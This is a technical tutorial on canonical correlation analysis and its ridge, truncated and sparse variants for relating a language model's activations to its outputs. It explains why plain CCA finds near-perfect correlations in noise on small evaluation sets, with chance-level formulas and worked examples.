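# Regularised canonical correlation analysis for relating an AI model's activations to its outputs on small evaluation sets

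## What canonical correlation analysis computes from activations and outputs

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of measurements on the same items. It finds a weighted sum of each set, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Harold Hotelling introduced it in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) for problems such as comparing people's scores on a battery of mental tests with their physical measurements. A full table of pairwise correlations is hard to read in such cases, and the aim is to find how many independent relations it contains and what they are.

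Interpretability researchers record a model's internal state and its response on each test item to learn which parts of the state go with which aspects of the responses. Internal states often have thousands of values, while a test may have only a few hundred items. Under those conditions, plain canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds near-perfect correlations in pure noise. Regularised CCA limits the weights or discards part of the data before fitting, but how much this helps on small test sets is an open question.

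### From a model to two tables

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each made of many units. Each unit produces a number for every input, called its activation. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), so each unit has one activation per token. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the vector that every block of the model reads from and adds to.

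The activation matrix X has n rows, one per evaluation item, and p columns, one per unit. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which brought CCA to the comparison of deep networks, represents a neuron as the list of its responses to the n items, which is one column of X. It represents a layer as the space that those columns span, and the calculation uses no other information about the network.

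A text has many tokens but only one row in X, so the analyst must choose what goes into that row, such as the activations at the last token before the answer or the average over tokens. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses the average for 627 sentences and twelve language models, reading the residual stream after every block. For single words inside a template, it averages over only that word's tokens. It also drops the first token of each sentence, and the last one where it is punctuation or a special symbol. In most of the models, those tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results, since a few huge values can badly distort a correlation. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses only the final layer, with words as rows, and reduces the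 columns to ten principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, before running CCA.

The output matrix Y has the same n rows and q columns, one per measured output. Several kinds of output fit:

- Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible class or next token before it turns them into probabilities. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of an image classifier with the logits of five classes, a fire engine and four breeds of dog.
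- Graded scores go in as they are. De Varda and colleagues used human ratings of words, with three columns for emotional tone and six for the senses.
- A yes/no label becomes a column of ones and zeros. De Varda and colleagues coded grammatical well-formedness this way. That is a property of the text the model reads, but a refusal or a wrong answer takes the same coding.
- Free text needs a second model, which converts each answer into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. Each number becomes a column, though no single column then means much.

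A language model typically computes its logits as weighted sums of its last layer's normalised activations, so CCA between those activations and the logits gives correlations of 1 for any set of evaluation items. When the outputs are logits, CCA is therefore informative only for earlier layers.

### The objective and its solution

Start by subtracting from every column its mean. Write a for the canonical weights of X, a list of p numbers, and b for those of Y, a list of q numbers. Then Xa and Yb are two columns with one number per item. Let Cxx be the covariance matrix of the columns of X, Cyy that of the columns of Y, and Cxy the table of covariances between the two sides. CCA chooses a and b to maximise

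correlation(Xa, Yb) = aᵀ Cxy b / √(aᵀ Cxx a × bᵀ Cyy b)

The numerator is the covariance of the two weighted sums, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying every weight in a by ten leaves the fraction unchanged, so the convention is to scale both sums to variance one. The fraction's maximum over all choices of weights is the first canonical correlation.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give the route to the solution that most software can follow directly. It begins by whitening each side, which means replacing the columns of X with new weighted sums of them that all have variance one and do not correlate with each other. Multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix does this. Whitening removes everything about how the units relate to one another, and likewise for the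 outputs, so that only the relation between the two sides remains:

M = Cxx^(−1/2) Cxy Cyy^(−1/2)

Each entry of the p-by-q matrix M is the correlation between one whitened column of X and one whitened column of Y. A singular value decomposition of M finds pairs of directions, one for X and one for Y, ordered by the strength of the link between them. These strengths are the singular values of M, and they are called the canonical correlations. Multiplying each direction by the inverse square root of its side's covariance matrix gives the weights for the original columns.

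A small case shows what this buys. Take two units and two outputs, already white, with these correlations between them:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No single unit correlates with a single output above 0.5, but the sum of the two units correlates with the sum of the two outputs at 0.8. Each sum has variance 2, since its parts are uncorrelated, and the covariance between the sums is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the correlation is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. Either unit alone correlates with the summed outputs at only 0.57, which accounts for 32 per cent of their variance. Because the units are uncorrelated, together they account for 64 per cent, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8.

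The second canonical pair consists of the differences, unit 1 minus unit 2 and output 1 minus output 2. Their covariance is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4, and dividing by 2 gives 0.2. A researcher scanning the table of pairs would have reported 0.5 and missed the stronger relation. (The same knack for adding up modest correlations works just as well on accidental ones.)

There are at most min(p, q) canonical correlations, because a p-by-q table has no more singular values than the length of its shorter side. With four thousand units and three outputs, there are at most three. Hotelling proved that if the canonical correlations differ, each weighted sum is uncorrelated with every other sum on either side except its partner. He also proved that the sums can be chosen to satisfy this when some of the correlations are equal. For the true covariances, the number of canonical correlations above zero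 is the number of independent components that the two sets have in common. Estimates from a sample are rarely exactly zero, even when the true correlations are.

### Weights are not loadings

Having found a strong correlation, a researcher will want to know which units are behind it, and the obvious move is to look for the largest weights. This can go badly wrong. Suppose two units correlate with each other at 0.5, and with a single output at 0.6 and 0.3. All columns have variance one. The best weights are proportional to the inverse of the units' correlation matrix times their correlations with the output, which works out as

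- unit 1: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.75 = 0.6
- unit 2: (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.75 = 0

Unit 2 gets a weight of exactly zero, even though it correlates with the output at 0.3 and its loading (its correlation with the weighted sum) is 0.5. The weight is zero because unit 1 already contains all the information that unit 2 has about the output.

A unit can also have a nonzero weight but a zero loading. If the same two units are kept but unit 2 is uncorrelated with the output, its weight is −0.4, compared with 0.8 for unit 1, and its loading is zero. Including unit 2 still raises the canonical correlation from 0.6 to about 0.69, because subtracting some of it removes a part of unit 1 that is unrelated to the output.

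A loading measures how closely a column moves with the weighted sum, while a weight measures what the column contributes once all the other columns are included. The two carry the same information in different forms. *Canonical Analysis* (McKeon, 1966) converts weights to loadings by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of their own side, provided the columns have variance one. The distinction disappears when the columns do not correlate with each other. Units in a network generally do correlate, so ranking them by weight can give a quite different order from ranking them by loading.

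In *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018) add that including or removing even one variable can change the whole solution. They consider CCA a poor choice for making strong statements about individual variables, and that seems right for a model's individual units too.

### Regression and discriminant analysis as special cases

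With one column on each side, CCA is ordinary correlation. With many units and one output, it is equivalent to multiple regression and adds nothing beyond it. The canonical correlation equals the multiple correlation coefficient, the square root of R², and the canonical weights are the least-squares coefficients up to scale. Interpretability researchers would call this regression a linear probe, a small model that predicts a label from activations.

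When responses are labelled as refusals, partial answers or full answers, one-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a one for the items in that category and a zero for the rest. McKeon shows that the canonical weights for X are then the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a method for telling groups apart. These weights make the differences between group averages as large as possible relative to the total variation, and the squared canonical correlation is the share of the weighted sum's variance that lies between the groups. One of the three columns is redundant because every row adds up to one, so at most two canonical correlations remain, and plain CCA software will fail to invert the columns' covariance matrix unless the user drops one.

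For a yes/no label these two cases coincide, and regression on the zeros and ones finds the same direction as the discriminant.

CCA is useful when there are several outputs and nobody knows in advance which combination of them the activations track. Hotelling described the aim as finding the best predictor in one set of variables and the function of the other set that it predicts most accurately. The calculation is symmetric, though. As Wang and colleagues point out, swapping X and Y leaves every canonical correlation unchanged, which is one reason a high value cannot show that the activations cause the outputs.

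### What the invariance means for a network

Hotelling looked for relations that stay the same under what he called "internal linear transformations". The canonical correlations do not change if we replace the p columns of X with p weighted sums of them from which the originals can be recovered, and do the same to Y with different weights. Rescaling a column and rotating the axes are both changes of this kind. Any weighted sum of the old columns is also a weighted sum of the new ones, so CCA searches the same set of candidates. Karakasis and Saad show that such a change only rotates or reflects the whitened table M on each side, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

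Canonical correlations don't change when the activations undergo an invertible linear transformation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains why this invariance is appealing for networks before arguing against it. A fully connected layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA, where A is invertible, and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product and everything downstream unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute identical functions with quite different activations, and it would be odd for a measure to treat them as different.

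They object that training does not have this symmetry. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large principal components. Scale therefore seems to carry information, which CCA discards. CCA gives a direction with very little of the variance as much weight as the dominant one if both correlate equally well with the outputs.

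The axes themselves may carry a little information too. De Varda and colleagues matched each unit of one language model to its best-correlated unit in another, then scored the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all twelve pairs of models. The best rotation they could find did far better than the native axes, so most of the shared structure lies along directions that don't match any single unit. CCA gives the same answer before and after any rotation, so it misses the native axes' small advantage over random ones. That seems a minor limitation for relating activations to outputs.

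Replacing the activations X with XA, where A is invertible, leaves the canonical correlations unchanged but changes the weights from a to A⁻¹a. The choice of axes can therefore affect whether unit 1,207 has a large weight, but not how strongly the layer relates to the outputs. Penalties on the weights generally break the invariance of the correlations.

### In-sample and held-out correlation

The correlation discussed so far is computed on the same items used to fit the weights. CCA chooses the weights that maximise this in-sample correlation, so adding a column to X can never lower the first canonical correlation, even if the column is random noise. CCA can give the new column a weight of zero, and it will usually find a weight that raises the correlation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing canonical correlations from tables with different numbers of columns.

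To compute the held-out correlation, the researcher applies the weights and column means from the fitting items to the activations and outputs of the remaining items, then correlates the two resulting columns. Because the weights are not refitted to these remaining items, the correlation can be well below the in-sample one and can even be negative. It estimates how strongly these weighted sums would correlate on new items of the same kind.

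Held-out items must not be closely related to the items used for fitting. When De Varda and colleagues compared language models with brain scans, they kept all the sentences of a passage on the same side of the split, because neighbouring sentences share content and the brain signal drifts slowly from one to the next. If an evaluation set has ten variants of each question, all ten need to stay on the same side too, or the held-out items will be near-copies of the fitted ones.

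According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary CCA needs, at a minimum, more observations than there are variables in the larger set. Neuroscience datasets often fall short of this. One study in their tutorial related about 3,000 brain connections to 111 psychiatric symptoms in 1,000 people, and had to use a penalised variant. Language model evaluations can fall further short. For example, a layer of 4,096 units with ten outputs and 300 items, which is not an unusual combination, gives about 0.07 samples per feature (the number of items divided by the total number of columns in X and Y). After centring, 300 rows can vary in at most 299 directions, so at least 3,797 of the 4,096 directions in X have no variance, and the inverse square root that whitening requires does not exist.

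## Why plain CCA finds strong correlations in noise

When the covariance matrix has no inverse, software can use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions along which the activations vary. With 4,096 units and 300 items, CCA then almost always returns a canonical correlation of exactly 1, even if the activations are random numbers.

An example with three items shows why. After centring, the three values in each column sum to zero. Suppose two units have the activations (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the output is (2, −1, −1). Twice the first unit minus the second gives the output exactly. Any other centred output (u, v, −u−v) is u times the first unit plus v times the second, so these two units fit any centred output perfectly. In general, n − 1 units can fit any centred output on n items perfectly, unless one centred unit is a linear combination of the others.

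### Every wide layer gets the same score

Kornblith and colleagues prove that CCA shares this problem with a family of measures. Their Theorem 1 covers any score s(X, Y) that stays the same when the activations X are multiplied by an invertible matrix. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two activation matrices, each with n rows (one per item) and p columns (one per unit). If both have rank n, meaning that their rows are linearly independent, then s(X₁, Y) = s(X₂, Y) for every Y. Rank n requires at least as many units as items.

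The proof builds a matrix A that turns one set of activations into the other:

1. Add p − n rows to X₁, chosen as a basis for the directions orthogonal to its existing rows. This gives a square, invertible matrix S₁.
2. Extend X₂ in the same way to get S₂.
3. Set A = S₁⁻¹S₂. This is invertible, and S₁A = S₂.
4. The first n rows of that equation are X₁A = X₂.

Multiplying the activations by A doesn't change the score, so s(X₁, Y) = s(X₁A, Y) = s(X₂, Y). Centring lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, and the same argument then works with n − 1 in place of n.

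The proof does not require X₂ to come from the same model, or from any model, so X₂ could be a table of random numbers. The theorem also applies to the R² of an unpenalised regression from activations to outputs, because mixing the units leaves that unchanged too. Kornblith and colleagues add that some networks have layers with more neurons than training examples, and they consider it unnatural for a measure to need more data than training did.

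The theorem also applies to held-out scores, because splitting the items, fitting the weights and scoring the rest together form one function of the activations on all n items. If mixing the units never changes the result of this function, every layer of rank n gets the same held-out score as a random table. A held-out score can therefore distinguish such layers only if the fitting method depends on the scale of the activations, as the canonical ridge does by penalising large weights.

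Giving up the invariance has a drawback, though. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescales the neurons of pretrained image classifiers without changing each network's function. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value was fully invariant to this rescaling. Armenta notes that raw CCA would have been invariant to it.

### A perfect correlation from p + q = n

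The first canonical correlation becomes useless before the layer is as wide as the evaluation set. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show this by counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, any two planes through the origin share at least a line. Centring four items leaves three dimensions, so two units span one plane and two outputs span another. A vector along their shared line is a weighted sum of the units and also of the outputs, so the first canonical correlation is 1.

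The p columns of X and the q columns of Y share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives one perfect correlation. The first appears when p + q reaches n, so with 200 items and five outputs, 195 principal components of the activations are enough to produce one.

Perfect correlations appear with fewer components when the answers are free text, because their embeddings have many columns. One hundred components and 100 embedding dimensions give one perfect correlation on 200 items, and 150 of each give 101.

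Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, note that the remaining correlations stay below 1 in this range, so they might still hold some information about the true ones. How to extract it is an open question. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, say the problem arises when the larger table has at least as many columns as there are items. The dimension count shows that plain CCA can fail with fewer columns than that, and noise can produce strong correlations with fewer still.

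### The chance level with one output

Suppose there is one output and it has nothing to do with the activations. After centring, it is a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the activations span p of them. No dimension is special, so on average a share p/(n − 1) of the output's variance falls within the activations' span. This share is R², the squared canonical correlation:

expected R² = p / (n − 1)

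For 200 items and 50 components, the expected R² from noise is 50/199, or about 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50. For Gaussian data, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the distribution of R² as a beta distribution, with a standard deviation here of about 0.04. A researcher who repeated the study with fresh noise would therefore keep finding a correlation of about 0.50, and might well mistake the agreement for a replication.

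The average also holds for non-Gaussian activations and for yes/no labels, as long as every ordering of the outputs over the items is equally likely.

### The chance level with several outputs

With several outputs, CCA can also choose which combination of them to fit, and the largest correlation rises further. If the two tables are independent, the squared canonical correlations still average p/(n − 1), provided p is the larger of the two column counts, but they spread out around that average. In 1980 Wachter worked out the shape of this spread for large tables. Write c1 = p/n and c2 = q/n. In the form that Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, use, the upper edge of the squared correlations is

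(√(c1(1 − c2)) + √(c2(1 − c1)))²

With 200 items, 50 components and five outputs, c1 = 0.25 and c2 = 0.025. The two roots are √0.24375 ≈ 0.494 and √0.01875 ≈ 0.137. Their sum is about 0.63, and its square is about 0.40. Independent noise therefore gives a canonical correlation of about 0.63, even after the researcher has reduced thousands of units to 50 components.

If c1 is the squared sine of one angle and c2 the squared sine of another, the formula gives the edge of the correlation as the sine of their sum. In the example the angles are 30° and about 9.1°, so the edge is the sine of 39.1°, or about 0.63. The angles add up to 90°, and the edge reaches 1, exactly when c1 + c2 = 1, which agrees with the dimension count.

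For 200 items, noise alone gives these correlations:

| Columns in X | 1 output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The column for one output is the square root of the expected R², and the other two columns use Wachter's edge. The level falls slowly as items are added, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With fifty components and five outputs, it would take 2,000 items for the edge to fall to 0.21.

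Wachter's result holds in the limit where n, p and q all grow together, so it is only approximate with five outputs. The largest noise correlation scatters around a value slightly below the edge, approximately following a skewed bell curve called the Tracy–Widom distribution. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, considers this approximation good enough for a first screening with as few as two variables. It implies that with 200 items, 50 components and five outputs, the largest noise correlation is typically about 0.60 and exceeds 0.65 about one time in twenty.

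These formulas don't include the correlations among the units. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that, for independent Gaussian tables, the distribution of the canonical correlations depends only on the three sizes n, p and q. Fifty units that nearly duplicate one another have the same chance level as 50 unrelated ones, because whitening rescales the tiny differences between them to unit variance. Under plain CCA, a layer whose variance lies almost entirely in three directions therefore has the same chance level as a layer with the same number of units and evenly spread variance.

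Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate two independent tables of 100 and 150 columns on 500 items. Every true correlation is zero, but the formula gives an upper edge of 0.86 for the sample canonical correlations. They warn that when tables have many columns, canonical correlations well above zero do not imply dependence.

### When a true correlation stands out

Now suppose that one weighted sum of the activations really does correlate with one weighted sum of the outputs, and that everything else is noise. By the true correlation I mean the one that CCA would find with unlimited items. Bao and colleagues prove that it has to pass a threshold before it affects the largest sample correlation at all. Its square, r, must exceed

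√(c1c2 / ((1 − c1)(1 − c2)))

When the squared true correlation r is below this threshold, the largest squared sample correlation converges to Wachter's edge, as it would for pure noise. When r is above the threshold, the limit is r(1 − c1 + c1/r)(1 − c2 + c2/r), which is larger than both the edge and r. With 200 items, 50 components and five outputs, the threshold is about 0.092, so the true correlation has to be above about 0.30 for the limit to exceed the edge.

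Passing the threshold does not make the weights accurate. Bykhovskaya and Gorin measure their error by comparing the estimated weighted sum with the true one on the fitted items. They treat the two columns as vectors and take the angle between them, whose cosine is the correlation between the two sums. (The angle between the weights themselves would change whenever someone rescaled a unit.) Their formulas give the following for the same example:

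| True correlation | Largest sample correlation | Angle, activations | Angle, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 0.63 | near 90° | near 90° |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 57° | 38° |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 44° | 24° |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 28° | 12° |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 14° | 5° |

The second column hardly changes as the true correlation rises from 0 to 0.50. On 200 items, a true correlation of 0.40 is above the threshold, but it produces a sample correlation of 0.65, which noise also exceeds one time in twenty. A true correlation of 0.50 should usually be distinguishable from noise, but not always, because its sample value has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

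Even then, CCA estimates the direction in the activations poorly. An angle of 44° means that about half of the variance of the estimated activation sum is unrelated to the true one. The estimated combination of outputs is closer to the truth because there are only five output weights to estimate. On a small evaluation set, CCA will usually identify which outputs go together more reliably than it identifies the activations behind them. Adding items helps only if the number of columns grows more slowly than the number of items, since the angles depend on the ratios n/p and n/q.

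Bykhovskaya and Gorin expected the angles to approach 90° for true correlations below the threshold, but did not prove it. *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA* (2026) proves, for Gaussian data, that the alignment between the sample and true directions changes at the same threshold as the correlations.

Bao and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 5,000 items each, with 500 columns on one side, 1,000 on the other, and true correlations of about 0.71, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.40. The theory predicts sample correlations of 0.81, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71, and the simulated values clustered around these predictions. The last prediction is the noise edge, because a true correlation of 0.40 is just below the threshold for those sizes.

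If the largest sample correlation is clearly above the edge, the researcher can also use the formulas in reverse to estimate the true correlation, and then the angles. In the running example, an observed correlation of 0.69 gives an estimate of 0.50.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin tested this theory on ten years of weekly share returns for 80 companies whose business follows the economic cycle and 80 whose does not. With 521 weeks of data, noise alone should produce canonical correlations as high as about 0.72. Most of the 80 canonical correlations followed the distribution that Wachter's result predicts for noise, and three were clearly above it. I find this the most encouraging evidence that the theory can describe real measurements, though the dataset has more than twice as many rows as the 200-item example and nobody knows the true correlations.

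Bykhovskaya and Gorin think that methods that look only at the canonical correlations probably can't find the correlations that plain CCA misses, citing a 2020 calculation by Johnstone and Onatski. *Optimal Spectral Algorithms for Correlated Two-view Models in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that below a certain strength of correlation, no test of any kind can tell signal from noise with an error rate that shrinks to zero. The proof assumes Gaussian tables whose columns are uncorrelated within each side, and true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. The last assumption doesn't hold for a researcher with good reason to think that only a few units matter, who could do better by building that belief into the fit. If the belief is wrong, the result may be misleading, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin caution that such assumptions can be hard to check.

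### What the theory assumes about the data

These results treat the items as independent draws from one distribution. Bykhovskaya and Gorin say that this assumption can be relaxed slightly for the corresponding test of independence, to rows that are merely uncorrelated, but cannot be dropped entirely. Evaluation sets often violate it. For example, if 200 items consist of 20 questions in ten wordings each, and the activations and outputs barely change between wordings, there are effectively 20 items. In that case, 19 components can produce a nearly perfect correlation from unrelated data, even though the formula with n = 200 and five outputs would put the noise edge at 0.45.

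The shape of the distributions matters less. The proof of the noise distribution treats one table as fixed and uses only the randomness of the other, so the activations can have any distribution if the outputs are Gaussian with independent rows. Graded scores and yes/no labels are not Gaussian, but the limits seem fairly robust. Bykhovskaya and Gorin ran one simulation with noise so heavy-tailed that its third moment does not exist. The theory predicted angles of 25.2° and 28.4°, and the simulation gave 25.9° and 29.8°. But that simulation used 8,000 items. With only 200, a few enormous activations paired with a few extreme scores could distort the results much more.

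The detection results also assume that only a few true correlations differ from zero. This assumption is harmless with five outputs but doubtful for embeddings with hundreds of columns, where many weak correlations may exist. Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe a more complicated limiting distribution for that case and know of no established method for recovering the true correlations.

A neural network computes its outputs from its activations, so independence between them is a strange hypothesis. The noise edge is a useful reference for the score, but a score at or below it is weak evidence that a layer is unrelated to the outputs. In the running example, any true correlation up to 0.30 would leave the score at the level that noise alone produces.

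Random-matrix theory also assumes that the number of columns is fixed in advance. Keeping 50 principal components lowers the chance level from 1 to 0.63, but it discards every direction with less variance, including any that may be related to the outputs. Trying several numbers of components and reporting the best result would raise the chance level again, and these formulas do not account for that increase.

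## What ridge, truncation and sparsity penalties change

Plain CCA can use a direction that barely varies as easily as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. The canonical ridge penalises low-variance directions more heavily, and truncation removes them. Sparse methods instead limit how many units can have a nonzero weight.

### The canonical ridge

Vinod proposed the canonical ridge in *Canonical Ridge and Econometrics of Joint Production* (1976). It adds a constant κ to the diagonal of each covariance matrix and maximises

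aᵀ Cxy b / √(aᵀ(Cxx + κx I)a × bᵀ(Cyy + κy I)b)

where I is the identity matrix. The extra term on the activation side is κx times the sum of the squared weights, so weights that reach a high correlation only by being enormous now score badly. The solution follows the same route as before, with Cxx + κx I in place of Cxx. That matrix always has an inverse when κx is above zero, however few items there are. *Canonical Correlation Analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization* (2020) gives an equivalent description, in which the ridge sets an upper limit on the sum of squared weights and a larger κ means a lower limit.

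The effect on a single direction is easiest to see with one output and no penalty on Y. Rotate the activations to their principal components, which don't correlate with each other. A component with variance λ and covariance c with the output gets the least-squares weight c/λ. Under the ridge it gets c/(λ + κ). The ridge has therefore multiplied the component's part in the fit by

λ / (λ + κ)

Directions with variance far above κ pass almost untouched, a direction with variance equal to κ loses half, and directions far below κ nearly vanish. (Some formulas add κ to XᵀX instead of the covariance matrix, and their κ has to be n − 1 times larger for the same effect.)

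### Truncation

Truncation replaces this sliding scale with a cut-off. In SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues first run a singular value decomposition on each table and keep enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance, on the grounds that many low-variance directions in a network are mostly noise. They then run plain CCA on the directions that remain. For a layer with four directions, the multipliers are:

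| Variance of the direction | Plain CCA | Ridge, κ = 0.1 | Truncation at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The 99 per cent rule offers less protection on a small evaluation set than it seems to. With 200 items, if the sample variance along the k-th principal direction is proportional to 1/k, the rule keeps 188 of the 199 available directions. A single output of pure noise then has a canonical correlation of √(188/199), or 0.97, with those directions. If the variance is proportional to 1/k², the rule keeps 47 directions and the noise correlation is 0.49. Using a fixed number of components, such as the ten in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, at least lets the analyst know the chance level beforehand.

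If a model's refusals depend on a direction with half a per cent of the variance, truncating at 99 per cent of the variance may well remove that direction, while a ridge penalty keeps a little of it.

### From CCA to CKA as the penalty grows

Kornblith and colleagues follow the canonical ridge from no penalty to an unlimited one. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal component of the activations, scaled to length one, with variance λᵢ, and let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the outputs. The sum of the squared canonical correlations is the sum of (uᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs of components. Under the ridge it becomes

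Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κx) × μⱼ/(μⱼ + κy) × (uᵢ·wⱼ)²

so each pair now counts according to the variance of both its members.

The singular values that make up this sum are no longer correlations, because the penalty sits in the denominator. They sink towards zero as κ grows, whatever the data. A researcher who wants a correlation has to compute it afresh from the two weighted sums, and one who wants an overall score has to divide out the effect of κ. With suitable divisors, Kornblith and colleagues obtain three familiar quantities:

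- With no penalty on either side, the score is the average squared canonical correlation.
- With an unlimited penalty on X and none on Y, it is the R² of a regression that predicts the activations from the outputs. (They assume that X is the narrower table. When X is wider, dividing by the sum of the X multipliers gives the same limit.)
- With an unlimited penalty on both, it is centred kernel alignment.

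Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between items. The first is XXᵀ, whose entry for two items is the dot product of their centred activations, and the second is YYᵀ. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, then divide by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. In terms of components,

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

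CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, meaning that the items resemble one another in the same pattern in the activations and the outputs. It is 0 when no activation column correlates with any output column.

In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) express CCA, truncated CCA and CKA as the same sum with different weights. They also use "CCA" for a version truncated to ten components per side, so CCA figures from different papers may not be comparable.

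The weights also approach a limit as κ grows. When κ is very large, the denominator of the ridge objective depends almost entirely on the lengths of a and b, so the best weights are those that maximise covariance for a fixed length, which is the objective of partial least squares (PLS). *Pyrcca* (2015), which presents a Python package for regularised CCA, describes PLS as CCA with an asymptotically large penalty. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, use a more convenient parameter, c. They replace Cxx with (1 − c)Cxx + cI, which gives plain CCA at c = 0 and PLS at c = 1.

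In the earlier example, two units correlate with each other at 0.5 and with the output at 0.6 and 0.3. Plain CCA gave the second unit a weight of zero. With κ = 1, its weight is 0.29 times that of the first unit, and under PLS it is half that of the first. The correlation between the weighted sum and the output falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59 to 0.57. A conclusion such as "unit 2 plays no part" can therefore depend on κ even when the correlation barely changes.

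Wells and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations modelled on a dataset of gut enzymes and metabolites. The loadings and the weighted sums were easier to estimate than the weights, and very different sets of weights could produce nearly the same weighted sums. They suggest that analysts should sometimes inspect the loadings closely rather than the weights.

### What a penalised score measures

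Kornblith and colleagues considered the canonical ridge for comparing networks and decided against it. They write that a well-chosen penalty improves prediction on new data but "makes the meaning of 'similarity' more ambiguous". They add that choosing κ by cross-validation is slow and that the resulting estimate would be biased by the sample size.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret these scores as the average agreement between linear readouts. We give each item a random target value, fit the best linear readout of that target from X and another from Y, and measure how well the two sets of predictions agree. Averaged over random targets and normalised, this agreement is the CCA score if the fit penalises only the size of the predictions, CKA if it penalises only the size of the weights, and a ridge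 version if it penalises both.

A score at any fixed κ has a definite meaning, but that meaning changes with κ. Two layers scored with different penalties are therefore not on one scale, which is a problem because the κ that predicts best will usually differ between layers. This matters less to a researcher relating activations to outputs, who mostly wants to know what the activations predict. Such a researcher can let κ vary between layers and compare held-out correlations. In simulations by Wells and colleagues, cross-validation usually picked a penalty close to the one that an analyst who knew the true distribution would have picked.

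### Sparse CCA

A ridge penalty shrinks the weights but almost never makes them exactly zero, so the result still involves all 4,096 units. Sparse CCA penalises the sum of the absolute weights (the lasso penalty), which sets many of them to zero and ideally leaves a short list of units that a person can examine.

The older algorithms alternate between the two tables. *Supervised Penalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2014) describes a version by Waaijenborg and Zwinderman that turns CCA into a pair of regressions. It starts with a weighted sum of the outputs. It regresses that sum on the activations with a penalty, then regresses the resulting activation sum on the outputs, and repeats. The penalty is an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

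Parkhomenko and colleagues set the ridge part to infinity. Each unit's weight then depends only on its own covariance with the output sum, as though no two units were correlated. A popular method by Witten and colleagues makes the same simplification by treating both covariance matrices as diagonal. Wells and colleagues classify such methods as sparse PLS, which did significantly worse in their simulations than the ridge, sparse and graphical forms of CCA.

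Witten's method can produce a second weighted sum that repeats most of the first. Wu and colleagues applied it to 30 measurements of gene activity in mouse cells, with 3,869 columns on one side and 476 on the other. The first two weighted sums should have been uncorrelated, but they correlated above 0.90. The genes in that dataset correlate strongly with one another, as do the units of a network.

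The method of Wu and colleagues, ECCAR, keeps the full covariances. It avoids alternating by estimating all the weights together in one p-by-q table B:

1. Choose B to minimise ½‖XBYᵀ/n − I‖² + ρ Σ|Bᵢⱼ|, where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.
2. Run a singular value decomposition on B and keep the first few pairs of directions.
3. Rescale each side so that the weighted sums have variance one and don't correlate with each other.

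Entry (i, j) of XBYᵀ scores item i's activations against item j's outputs. The target is the identity matrix, so the score should be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, and with enough items, the solution is Cxx⁻¹ Cxy Cyy⁻¹, which contains plain CCA's weights and correlations. This formulation turns CCA into a regression problem with a low-rank solution, called reduced-rank regression.

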